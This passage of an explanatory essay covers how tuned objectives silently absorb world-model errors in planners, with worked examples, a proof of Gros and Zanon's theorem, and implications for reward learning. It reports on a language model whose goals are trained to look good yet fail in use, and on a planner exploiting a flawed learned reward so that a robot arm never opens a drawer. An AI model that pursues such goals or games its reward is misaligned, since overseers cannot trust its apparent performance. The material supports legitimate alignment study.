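# Learned objectives that absorb world-model errors, and what this means for value learning

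## Planners, models and objectives

A planner is a procedure that picks actions by predicting their results with a model of the world and scoring those results with an objective, a number to minimize or maximize. Route-finding software, factory controllers and robot cars all plan this way. When the model is wrong, engineers can correct it, or they can leave it alone and adjust the objective until the actions improve. Adjusting the objective often takes less work, but the objective then combines what somebody wants with a correction for the model's errors.

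A delivery company uses software to decide when each van leaves the depot. Each minute a van waits at the customer's door costs the company 1 dollar in wages, and the company estimates that each minute of lateness costs 4 dollars. At those prices, the cheapest departure time gets the van there on time in four trips out of five, since the best on-time share is 4/(4 + 1). Suppose the software's model has a certain trip taking 30 to 90 minutes, all equally likely, while the real trip takes 36 to 96. The software sends the van off 78 minutes ahead, and the van is late three times in ten instead of two. A manager notices and raises the lateness penalty to 9 dollars a minute. The software then allows 84 minutes, which is right for the real trip. The company still doesn't think a minute of lateness costs 9 dollars; the extra 5 dollars compensate for the model underestimating the trip by six minutes.

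Real routing software contains penalties of this kind. *Vehicle Routing with Time-Dependent Travel Times* (2022) compares plans that assume fixed travel times with plans that let them vary over the day, on test problems with thousands of one-hour delivery windows. One way it reduces lateness is to add an artificial charge of 1 dollar for arriving 10 to 15 minutes before the deadline, 2 dollars for 5 to 10 minutes before, and 4 dollars for the last five minutes. Customers presumably don't mind a parcel arriving twelve minutes before the deadline, but the charge makes the planner leave slack in the schedule. When the planner uses average travel times, this reduces late arrivals but doesn't prevent them all.

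According to *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017), the deterministic models used in industry, which plan as if the future were certain, almost always include adjustments for uncertainty. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022) defends this as a method in its own right, which keeps the simple model, adds adjustable parameters, and tunes them in a realistic simulator. The resulting planner needs about as much computation as the simple model did, far less than planning with an accurate account of the uncertainty.

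### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting for planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$ (where the van is, what time it is), a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a stage cost $L(s,a)$, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The true dynamics are the probabilities $P$ that hold in the real world. A planner uses a model of them, $\hat P$, which may differ from $P$.

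A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. In the notation of control engineering, which Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set beside that of machine learning, the value function is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} L(s_k, a_k) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

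the total discounted cost to expect from state $s$ onward under the policy. The action-value function fixes the first action as well:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} L(s_k, a_k) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big],$$

the cost to expect from taking $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the versions that belong to an optimal policy, and the Bellman equation ties them together:

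$$Q^{*}(s,a) = L(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad V^{*}(s) = \min_a Q^{*}(s,a).$$

The cost of an action is what it costs now plus the expected cost of carrying on as well as possible from wherever it leads. The advantage,

$$A^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s),$$

is how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action has advantage zero.

Control engineers minimise costs, while people who work on reward learning maximise rewards. The two conventions are equivalent because a reward $R$ is a negated cost. Switching from costs to rewards changes "min" to "max" and makes the advantage zero or negative instead of zero or positive.

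For example, a van at a junction can take the motorway at a cost of 10 or side streets at a cost of 20. The side streets always lead to a clear road, with a remaining cost of 5. The motorway leads to the same clear road with probability 0.8 and to a jam, with a remaining cost of 40, with probability 0.2. Without discounting, the motorway's expected cost is 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 22 and the side streets' is 25, so the motorway is the better choice and the side streets have an advantage (extra cost over the best action) of 3. If the true chance of a jam is 0.4, the motorway's expected cost is 29 and the van should take the side streets. The stage costs are the same in both calculations, so the model's error enters only through the probabilities in the Bellman equation's expectation.

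For small problems, a computer can solve that equation by iteration. It starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. If the discount factor is below 1, the guesses converge on the single solution. This is impractical for large problems because they have too many states. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a grid of $N$ points for each of $d$ continuous quantities has $N^d$ states. Ten quantities at a hundred points each give $10^{20}$ states.

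### Planning over a short horizon

Model predictive control gets round the size of the problem by solving a small piece of it, over and over. From the present state the controller predicts, with its model, where each candidate sequence of actions would lead over the next $N$ steps. It finds the cheapest sequence, carries out the first action only, observes the state that results, and starts again. In its most common form the model $f$ is deterministic, one predicted next state for each state and action, and the problem at every step is

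$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k L(x_k,u_k) + \gamma^N \bar V(x_N), \qquad x_0 = s,\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k).$$

Here $x$ and $u$ are the planned states and actions, which need not match what later happens.

The stage cost $L$ scores each step inside the horizon. The terminal cost $\bar V$ scores the plan's final state, to account for all costs after the horizon. Ideally it would equal $V^*$. With that terminal cost and a perfect model, a one-step horizon would be enough, because the planning problem would then be the Bellman equation. In practice, Reiter and colleagues report, designers often choose the terminal cost by rule of thumb or set it to zero, and rely on the longest horizon their computers can handle.

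A planning horizon that is too short can make a controller choose worse actions. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) simulates a robot car that comes up behind a slower one. Changing lanes would be better over the whole 15-step drive, but the controller plans only 5 steps ahead. Those 5 steps include the penalty for crossing the lane line but not most of the gain in speed, so the car brakes and stays in its lane.

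Replanning at every step limits the effect of model errors, since each new plan starts from where the car actually is. It gives less protection against an error that always points the same way. If the model omits a steady crosswind, every new plan omits it too, and Jain and colleagues note that such systematic errors can compound along the route. Improving the model is the obvious fix, but adjusting the costs can also help. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under some conditions this adjustment can fully compensate for a wrong model.

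### Learning an objective from people

In the methods described so far, a person writes the objective. Reward learning instead infers it from a person's actions, comparisons or other feedback. Inferring it from observed actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses planning by taking the environment and the behaviour as given and finding a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a psychologist who watches a mouse to learn what motivates it. Economists have long done much the same and call it dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model of route preferences, which has 360 million parameters, uses data from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

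Running planning backwards requires an assumption about how the person plans. The simplest is that people always take the best action. Since they plainly do not, a common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational policy,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta A^{*}(s,a)\big),$$

with the advantage in its reward form: better actions are more likely, and the number $\beta$ sets how much more likely. The advantage depends on transition probabilities as well as on rewards, so the method also needs an assumption about what the person believes the actions will do. Very often researchers assume that the person's beliefs are simply correct.

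Even if every assumption is right, the data may not determine the reward. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely. Rewards generally are not identifiable. A reward that is the same for every outcome makes any behaviour optimal, including whatever behaviour the researcher saw, and doubling every reward does not change which choices are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a reward that the data can only narrow to a family as partially identifiable. Picking the wrong member of the family does no harm if every member leads to the same result in the application at hand.

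One such family comes up constantly. Potential shaping replaces a reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state (zero in states where the task has ended). Along a path each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step takes it away again, so with discounting everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state alone. Every policy's total from that state shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stands. If the potential is higher nearer the customer, a van collects a bonus for approaching and pays it back for retreating, and it gains nothing by driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced the idea and proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe unless one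 knows more about the decision process. For known, fixed dynamics, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that potential shaping is also essentially all that stays hidden when the demonstrator chooses in a softened way much like the Boltzmann one.

The formula above uses the state $s'$ that actually follows. Many rewards depend only on the state and the action, so their shaping term has to use the average of $\Phi(s')$ under the current transition probabilities. In the junction example, suppose the jam has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With a 0.2 chance of a jam, the shaped reward for the motorway includes a fixed bonus of 2. If the chance rises to 0.4, the bonus should be 4, but the reward still includes 2. Rawat and Rust conclude more generally that shaped rewards of this type preserve behaviour under the dynamics for which they were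 computed, but can change it under others.

### What people want, what they state, what the planner optimises

The word "objective" can refer to three things, which are easily confused. The delivery company presumably wants something like customers who keep ordering and drivers who do not quit. Its stated objective was 1 dollar per minute of waiting and 4 dollars per minute of lateness. The software ended up minimising the tuned objective, which raised the lateness figure from 4 dollars to 9.

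The gap between what a designer wants and what the designer states is familiar. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write $r^*$ for the designer's preferences over outcomes and assume these are too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation, $\hat r$. The gap between the stated and the tuned objective has a different origin, because the manager would have had good reason to enter 9 dollars even if lateness cost the company exactly 4.

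Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask whether an artificial agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. They answer that an agent with limited foresight or a poor model often does better by the designer's standard when it pursues a different goal. They also conjecture that the benefit disappears for an agent without such limits. They call the designer's goal the objective reward and the agent's goal the internal reward. Jain and colleagues write $C$ for the true cost and $C'$ for the surrogate the planner uses. Gros and Zanon write $L$ for the stated objective and $\hat L$ for the one the planner uses.

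Textbooks advise against giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's stated objective. Sutton and Barto's standard introduction to reinforcement learning says to use reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote this advice and report that 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their test case is a small grid world in which the agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The stated objective gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The best reward that earlier researchers had found for a version of the task also gives a hungry agent a slightly higher reward once it has drunk.

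A tuned objective can depart from the stated one even when no world model is wrong. In this grid world, rewarding the agent for drinking helps many learning algorithms solve the task faster. The departure can come from slow learning, a short horizon or a wrong model, and sometimes from a designer's mistake. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design rewards for the grid world, 53 per cent produced one whose optimal behaviour did not match the task.

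## What it means for an objective to absorb a model error

Designers adjust objectives for many reasons, and only some of the adjustments make up for a wrong model. Write $\pi^*(P, L)$ for the best policy under dynamics $P$ and cost $L$, leaving ties aside. A tuned objective $\hat L$ absorbs the error of a model $\hat P$ if

$$\pi^*(\hat P, \hat L) = \pi^*(P, L) \quad \text{although} \quad \pi^*(\hat P, L) \neq \pi^*(P, L).$$

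The equation means that the wrong model and the tuned objective together yield the same actions as the true dynamics and the stated objective. The inequality means that the wrong model with the stated objective would yield different actions. So $\hat L$ cannot be just a rescaled or shaped version of $L$. Rescaling and potential shaping leave the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, including $\hat P$, so the planner would still choose the wrong actions.

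The absorbed term is the part of $\hat L - L$ due to the model's error. Tuning can restore the right actions completely under the conditions of Gros and Zanon's theorem, but often it only brings the actions closer to the right ones, in which case the absorption is partial.

### A shop with a bad forecast

A shop orders a perishable product every morning. Each unit it runs short costs 3 dollars in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 1 dollar. These stated costs are accurate. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, but the shop forecasts that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80.

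Suppose the shop is about to order $q$ units and considers one more. If demand turns out below $q$, the extra unit is left over and costs 1 dollar. Otherwise it saves 3 dollars. At the best order the two balance:

$$1 \cdot F(q) = 3 \cdot \big(1 - F(q)\big), \quad\text{so}\quad F(q) = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75,$$

where $F(q)$ is the probability that demand is below $q$. Under the true demand $F(q) = q/100$, and the right order is 75. Under the forecast $F(q) = q/80$, and the software orders 60.

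The owner sees too many empty shelves and raises the shortage cost in the software. With a shortage cost of $c$, the software orders $80 \cdot c/(c+1)$ units, so when $c$ is 15 it orders 80 × 15/16 = 75. The shop now orders what it would order with a perfect forecast and the stated costs. The absorbed term is the 12 dollars the owner added to the cost of each unit short.

The owner could also have lowered the leftover cost from 1 dollar to 20 cents, since 3/(3 + 0.2) is 15/16 too. The absorbed term would then be minus 80 cents for each unit left over. Someone reading the settings might wrongly conclude that the owner dreads empty shelves in the first case and hardly minds waste in the second.

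Later the shop buys a better forecast, which correctly puts demand between 0 and 100, and nobody touches the 15. The order becomes 100 × 15/16 = 93.75. To see what this costs, take the true demand and the true prices. An order of $q$ leaves $q^2/200$ units over on average and falls short by $(100-q)^2/200$ units, so the expected daily cost is

$$C(q) = \frac{q^2}{200} + 3 \cdot \frac{(100-q)^2}{200}.$$

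| Forecast range | Shortage cost in the software | Order | Cost of leftovers | Cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | 3 | 60 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 42.0 |
| 0 to 80 | 15 | 75 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 15 | 93.75 | 43.9 | 0.6 | 44.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 3 | 75 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 |

With the better forecast, the shop loses about 7 dollars a day more than it did just before, and about 2.50 more than before any tuning. The cost formula equals $37.5 + (q-75)^2/50$, so ordering too much is as bad as ordering too little by the same amount. The order was 15 units too small with the old forecast and the stated costs, and it is 18.75 units too large with the new forecast and the old correction. Not every model improvement does this much harm, but here the outdated correction is enough to cause it.

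### Why performance tests miss it

Before the new forecast arrives, the shop's results look normal. A second shop with the right forecast and the right costs would also order 75 units every morning, throw away the same amount and run out on the same days. A performance test checks the actions that the model and the objective produce together, so it cannot show whether there is a correction or which of the two contains it.

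The predicted cost also matches the actual one. For an order of 75, the software predicts 75²/160 = 35.2 units left over and 5²/160 = 0.16 units short. At 1 dollar per leftover unit and 15 dollars per missed sale, that comes to 37.5 dollars a day, which is what the shop actually loses. The exact match is specific to uniform demand that starts at zero. Checking either the model or the objective on its own would reveal the problem. Demand exceeds 80 units one day in five, which should never happen under the forecast, and an accountant could confirm that a missed sale costs 3 dollars. But the owner has little reason to check while the results look fine.

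Engineers often find the correction by tuning, without working it out. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) derives a modified stage cost that compensates for a bounded mismatch between model and reality, but notes that engineers cannot use it directly because they do not know it in advance. They have to search for settings that perform well, and the search does not reveal what those settings correct for. It helps to separate the parameters by role. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) distinguishes the parameters of the prediction model from those that tune the controller, and leaves a basic cost, such as one with known prices, outside both groups.

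Something similar could happen inside a language model. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) considers a model that has learned, just from predicting text, to plan towards goals using a world model. Further training on human feedback might then change its goals until the behaviour looks good. The flaws would show only in use, for example when the model plans further ahead or meets situations absent from training. Dragan is worried about wrong goals of any origin, but this training would also favour a goal that happened to compensate for an error in the world model.

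### Tastes that correct beliefs

Evolution may have tuned objectives in the same way. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake when only descendants count in evolution. They answer that people understand the consequences of their actions imperfectly, and these tastes make up for some of the errors.

In their model a creature can accept an option, such as eating, or reject it. Accepting leads to success (living long enough to reproduce) with probability $p$, and rejecting with probability $q$. The creature estimates the difference $p - q$ as $\delta$. It values success at 1 and the act of accepting at $y$, so it accepts when $y + \delta > 0$. The value of $y$ that leads to the most successes satisfies

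$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,\big] = 0.$$

The creature should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best $y$ is zero, and it needs no taste for eating for its own sake.

Suppose the creature perceives $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, exactly. The true $q$ is always 1/3, but the creature's impression of $q$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $p$ and the impression are equal, $p$ averages 1/2, so eating is really better by 1/6. When the creature's estimate $t$ of $p - q$ is zero or below, the true difference averages $1/6 + t/2$, which reaches zero at $t = -1/3$. The best $y$ is therefore 1/3, which means valuing eating itself a third as much as success. The creature still makes mistakes because a fixed value for eating can't correct an impression that varies at random, so the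 objective absorbs only part of the error.

The size of the correction depends on the error in close decisions, not on the average error. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which a creature overrates eating on average but still benefits from an additional taste for it. Similarly, the shop's forecast would need no correction if its average were wrong but its 75th percentile were right.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusts tastes instead of beliefs because mutations can easily strengthen an urge, whereas it is vastly harder to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, an SFU seminar abstract, makes a related point about food. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, while the individual knows where to find it, and a taste for food lets the individual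 act on both. Such tastes can outlast the ignorance they make up for. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) gives the example of people who stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless.

### Objectives that differ for other reasons

Suppose the shop's owner had misjudged the cost of a missed sale and entered 15 dollars on the first day. With a correct forecast, the software would have ordered 93.75 units from the start, and the waste would have been obvious. A perfect model would not have helped, because the objective itself was wrong, like the approximations of complex preferences that Marklund and colleagues study.

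*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) assumes that designers make such mistakes. It treats the reward a designer writes as a clue to the intended reward, chosen to work well in the world model the designer had in mind. A robot can infer from it a range of rewards the designer may have meant, and avoid states where these differ. The same kind of reasoning could undo the shop's absorption, but it needs more information than the shortage cost of 15. Someone who knew the old forecast could work out that 15 meant an order of 75, and would then need the true demand to get from 75 back to a shortage cost of 3.

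A false belief can also enter an objective through reward learning. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back in on the right, and so prefers the robot to move left. One standard method assumes the person's beliefs are correct, so it infers a large reward on the left. Although the error is the person's, a planner optimizing this reward would go the wrong way from the start, even with a perfect model.

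Some tuned objectives compensate for a planner's limits instead of its model's errors. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tunes the costs of a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, until the costs it predicts come close to those measured over long runs. The weights on the plan's final state grow considerably, which compensates for the planner's short horizon. This compensation would be needed even if the model were perfect. But a real robot's model also has errors, and the same weights could absorb some of them unnoticed.

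Slow learning can change the best objective even more. Sorg simulated an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. The agent learned by trial and error and had no world model. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but too late for it to be worthwhile.

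Potential shaping never reverses the best policy like this, and in its original form it stays harmless even when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues describe a less robust change to the reward, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For the van at the junction, a bonus of 1 for finding the motorway clear and a penalty of 4 for a jam cancel out when the chance of a jam is 0.2. If the chance rises to 0.4, the motorway's average reward falls by 1. S′-redistribution is as hard to notice as absorption while the probabilities hold, but it does not correct any error.

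### When a planner exploits a flawed objective

Planners can also do badly because they search hard enough to find the flaws in an objective. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this on simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it.

At every step, the planner starts from the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It makes 256 noisy variants of that plan, each normally 20 steps long, and scores them with a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of clips. Then it averages the variants, giving more weight to those with better scores, and carries out the first action of the average. A temperature setting determines how much more weight the better variants get. In gentle search the variants count almost equally, while in hard search the best-scoring one dominates.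 In the main experiments the planner predicted results with the simulator itself, so its model was exact.

The worst results came from a robot arm that had to open a drawer. One author compared 300 pairs of clips, calling 18 per cent of them ties and agreeing with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the rest. The network trained on these judgements predicted held-out ones with 97 per cent accuracy. Yet under hard search the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitating policy without search opened it in all 10 runs. The true return was 216 with hard search and 898 without the planner. When Bakshi and Bose gave the planner the true reward, hard search raised the return to 1,090.

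Other tasks gave milder or mixed results. On a simulated running robot with a reward learned from crowd-sourced labels, going from gentle to hard search cut the true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980. On a window-opening task, search helped even with the learned reward. Hard search still lowered the drawer return, from 842 to 650, when the dynamics model was learned rather than exact.

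The accuracy figures gave no warning because they came from clips unlike the plans that the planner was comparing. A drawer network that had learned from 500 simulated judgements predicted 88 per cent of held-out ones, but across the planner's own proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that explains why this matters:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e \, s.$$

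Here $\Delta$ is the true gain from weighting some plans more than others, $\hat\Delta$ is the gain according to the learned scores, and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the scoring error across the plans. The number $s$ measures how far the weights are from equal. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm because it doesn't change the weights. When one plan out of 256 gets all the weight, $s$ is about 16, so even errors that vary little between plans can cancel the apparent gain.

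Bakshi and Bose's remedy was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and use the rankings to decide how hard to search. This kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's return on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. A real robot would need a person to do the ranking, and the study's human labels came from only two people, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

Restoring the right objective improves Bakshi and Bose's planner, because the learned reward was the problem. But it makes things worse in the shop with the old forecast, because the order drops from 75 back to 60. Exploitation also shows up in an ordinary performance test, because the drawer stays shut.

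### Safety margins and fast watches

Engineers have long allowed for uncertain predictions by adding a margin. In the traditional method for aerospace structures, which Larsen and Raju describe in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, engineers determine a limit load and design the structure for that load times a factor of safety. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors and allows lower ones if a risk assessment justifies them. The estimate and the margin remain separate numbers, so engineers can change one when the other changes. *Factors of safety* (2025) explains that greater uncertainty calls for a larger factor, and that a smaller one is enough when the maximum load is well known, as with a water tank.

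The shop could have kept its shortage cost at 3 dollars, added 15 units to every order, and noted that the forecast runs low. It would still have ordered 75 units, and whoever installed the better forecast could have read the note and removed the extra units. A note beside the 15-dollar shortage cost would also have helped. That cost would still fit the definition of absorption, but the adjustment would be documented.

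If part of a safety factor covers crude load estimates, better estimates should allow a smaller factor, but engineers who have lost the note explaining the factor can't tell how much smaller. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, recall that designers in the 1920s and early 1930s spread the loads over wing and tail without considering aerodynamics. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, report that regulations require a factor of 1.5 for aircraft and that various spacecraft have used 1.4. They wrote the paper to explain where these factors come from and how to interpret them.

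Such a factor is still not an absorbed term, because everyone can see that it is a margin and what it multiplies. The shop's equivalent would be ordering 15 extra units under a rule that nobody can explain. A new manager could notice that rule and try dropping it, whereas a shortage cost of 15 dollars looks like a fact about the business.

Schelling (1980) mentions chronically late people who set their watches ahead, hoping to fool themselves. They change their model, here their belief about the time, and leave their objective alone. This is the reverse of absorption, because a false belief makes up for a fault elsewhere, perhaps that they care too little about punctuality when it is time to leave. An observer who sees them arrive on time cannot tell whether the cause was a false belief or good planning.

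Setting a watch fast works only if the wearer doesn't know the offset. The Browser's *Thinking Fast And Slow* points out that a wearer who knows the watch is five minutes fast will compensate, and it suggests an app that makes a watch run fast by a random amount, say between zero and ten minutes. *experiments with a random clock* describes a similar attempt, in which someone shuffled a watch and an alarm clock, waited until the real time was uncertain by ten minutes or so, and then set both to a time that a script chose. Someone who finds out the offset will be late again, because the correction was part of the false belief. The shop's correction is in its objective, so it remains when the forecast improves, and the shop orders too much.

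## The control theorem: a wrong model with an altered cost can still act optimally

In the shop example, changing one price made a wrong forecast yield the right order. Gros and Zanon proved that such corrections exist far more generally. For a Markov decision process with a stated cost and a wrong model, there is another stage cost that makes a planner using the wrong model choose exactly the actions that are optimal under the true dynamics and the stated cost. This holds under conditions that rule out infinite costs. The proof gives a formula for the new cost, so one can calculate the absorbed term instead of searching for it.

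### The altered cost

Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the optimal value functions for the true dynamics $P$ and the stated cost $L$. The planner's model is $\hat P$. Gros and Zanon define the altered cost as

$$\hat L(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where the subscript means that the average uses the model's probabilities. The Bellman equation gives $Q^*(s,a) = L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V^*(s') \mid s,a]$, and putting this into the definition yields

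$$\hat L(s,a) = L(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

The absorbed term is everything after $L(s,a)$. It is the amount by which the model underestimates the future cost of an action, so adding it raises the cost of actions whose consequences look too good under the model and lowers the cost of those whose consequences look too bad. If the model gives the right average of $V^*$ for every action, the absorbed term is zero, however wrong the model is in other respects.

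Suppose, in the van example, that the true chance of a jam on the motorway is 0.4 but the model uses 0.2. The remaining cost is 5 if the road is clear and 40 if it is jammed, so the true expected remaining cost after choosing the motorway is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19, while the model gives 12. The absorbed term is therefore 7 for the motorway and 0 for the side streets. Raising the motorway's stage cost from 10 to 17 brings the planner's total to the true 29, so the van takes the side streets. To someone reading the settings, the extra 7 would look like a toll, but it only corrects the model's error about jams.

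The theorem concerns a planner that uses the model $\hat P$, the stage cost $\hat L$, a horizon of any length $N$ and the terminal cost $V^*$. Three things then hold:

1. The total cost that the planner predicts from a state equals the true optimal cost, $\hat V_N(s) = V^*(s)$.
2. The planner's policy is the true optimal policy, $\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)$.
3. The planner's valuation of each action is also right, $\hat Q_N(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)$, for every action after which the model's expected $V^*$ is finite.

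These results hold for starting states from which the expected value of $V^*(\hat s_k)$ is finite for every $k$, where $\hat s_k$ is the state the model predicts $k$ steps ahead when the planner follows $\pi^*$. The condition matters because Gros and Zanon express constraints as infinite costs. Suppose a robot must never touch a wall, and the model wrongly predicts that even the best policy will drive the robot into it. The theorem then gives no guarantee for that starting state, even though the real robot would pass the wall safely.

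In the shop example, predicted and actual costs matched only because demand had a special shape. Here the first of the three results guarantees the match, so comparing predicted and actual total costs will never reveal that the model is wrong, though comparing predicted and actual states would.

### The proof

Take any policy $\pi$ and add up what the planner expects it to cost:

$$\hat V^{\pi}_N(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k \hat L(\hat s_k,a_k) + \gamma^N V^*(\hat s_N)\Big], \qquad \hat s_0 = s.$$

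Now replace $\hat L$ by its definition. The predicted states follow the model, so the average of $V^*$ inside $\hat L$ is just the average of $V^*$ at the next predicted state. On average, step $k$ therefore contributes

$$\gamma^k Q^*(\hat s_k,a_k) - \gamma^{k+1} V^*(\hat s_{k+1}).$$

Each step subtracts the value of the state it leads to, and the following step adds the $Q^*$ of an action taken in that same state. Pairing the two gives $\gamma^{k+1}\big(Q^* - V^*\big)$, which is a discounted advantage. The last step has no successor, but the terminal cost cancels what it subtracts. That leaves the $Q^*$ of the very first action, which equals $V^*(s)$ plus the advantage of that action. The whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

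$$\hat V^{\pi}_N(s) = V^*(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k A^*(\hat s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

In the cost convention, an advantage is never negative, and it is zero for the best action. The policy $\pi^*$ therefore makes every term of the sum zero, which no policy can improve on. So the planner's minimum is $V^*(s)$ and $\pi^*$ attains it, which proves the first two results. For the third, if the first action is fixed and the planner acts optimally afterwards, the remaining cost is $V^*$. The planner's action value is then $\hat L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V^*(s')]$, which is $Q^*(s,a)$ by definition.

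In the last formula, the model still determines which states $\hat s_k$ the planner simulates. It doesn't matter which states these are, because the best policy has zero advantage in all of them. The finiteness condition ensures that the cancellation never subtracts infinity from infinity.

With an infinite horizon, there is no terminal cost to absorb the final subtraction, so a term $-\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(\hat s_N)]$ remains. Gros and Zanon's corollary for this case assumes that this term shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. They interpret the assumption as a stability condition, roughly that the model must predict that the system settles down under the optimal policy. The condition isn't needed for a finite horizon with the right terminal cost, but they still consider it highly desirable because it limits how much the plan depends on the terminal cost.

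### A worked example

Let $s$ be a machine's distance from its target and $a$ a push that changes it, so that the true dynamics are $s' = s + a$. The stated cost is $s^2 + 2a^2$ per step, without discounting or noise. Gros and Zanon use this case because every quantity has an exact value. Suppose the optimal cost has the form $V^*(s) = S s^2$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$S s^2 = \min_a \big[s^2 + 2a^2 + S(s+a)^2\big].$$

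The minimum is at $a = -\tfrac{S}{2+S}\,s$, and substituting it gives $S^2 - S - 2 = 0$, so $S = 2$ and $a = -0.5s$. Control engineers call the 0.5 the gain. The best policy halves the distance at every step, and its total cost from a distance of 1 is 2. The action-value function is $Q^*(s,a) = s^2 + 2a^2 + 2(s+a)^2 = 3s^2 + 4sa + 4a^2$.

Now give the planner the wrong model $s' = 0.5s + a$, which has half the distance vanishing by itself. With the stated costs and an infinite horizon, the planner pushes too weakly, with a gain of only 0.19. The altered cost is

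$$\hat L(s,a) = 3s^2 + 4sa + 4a^2 - 2(0.5s + a)^2 = 2.5s^2 + 2sa + 2a^2.$$

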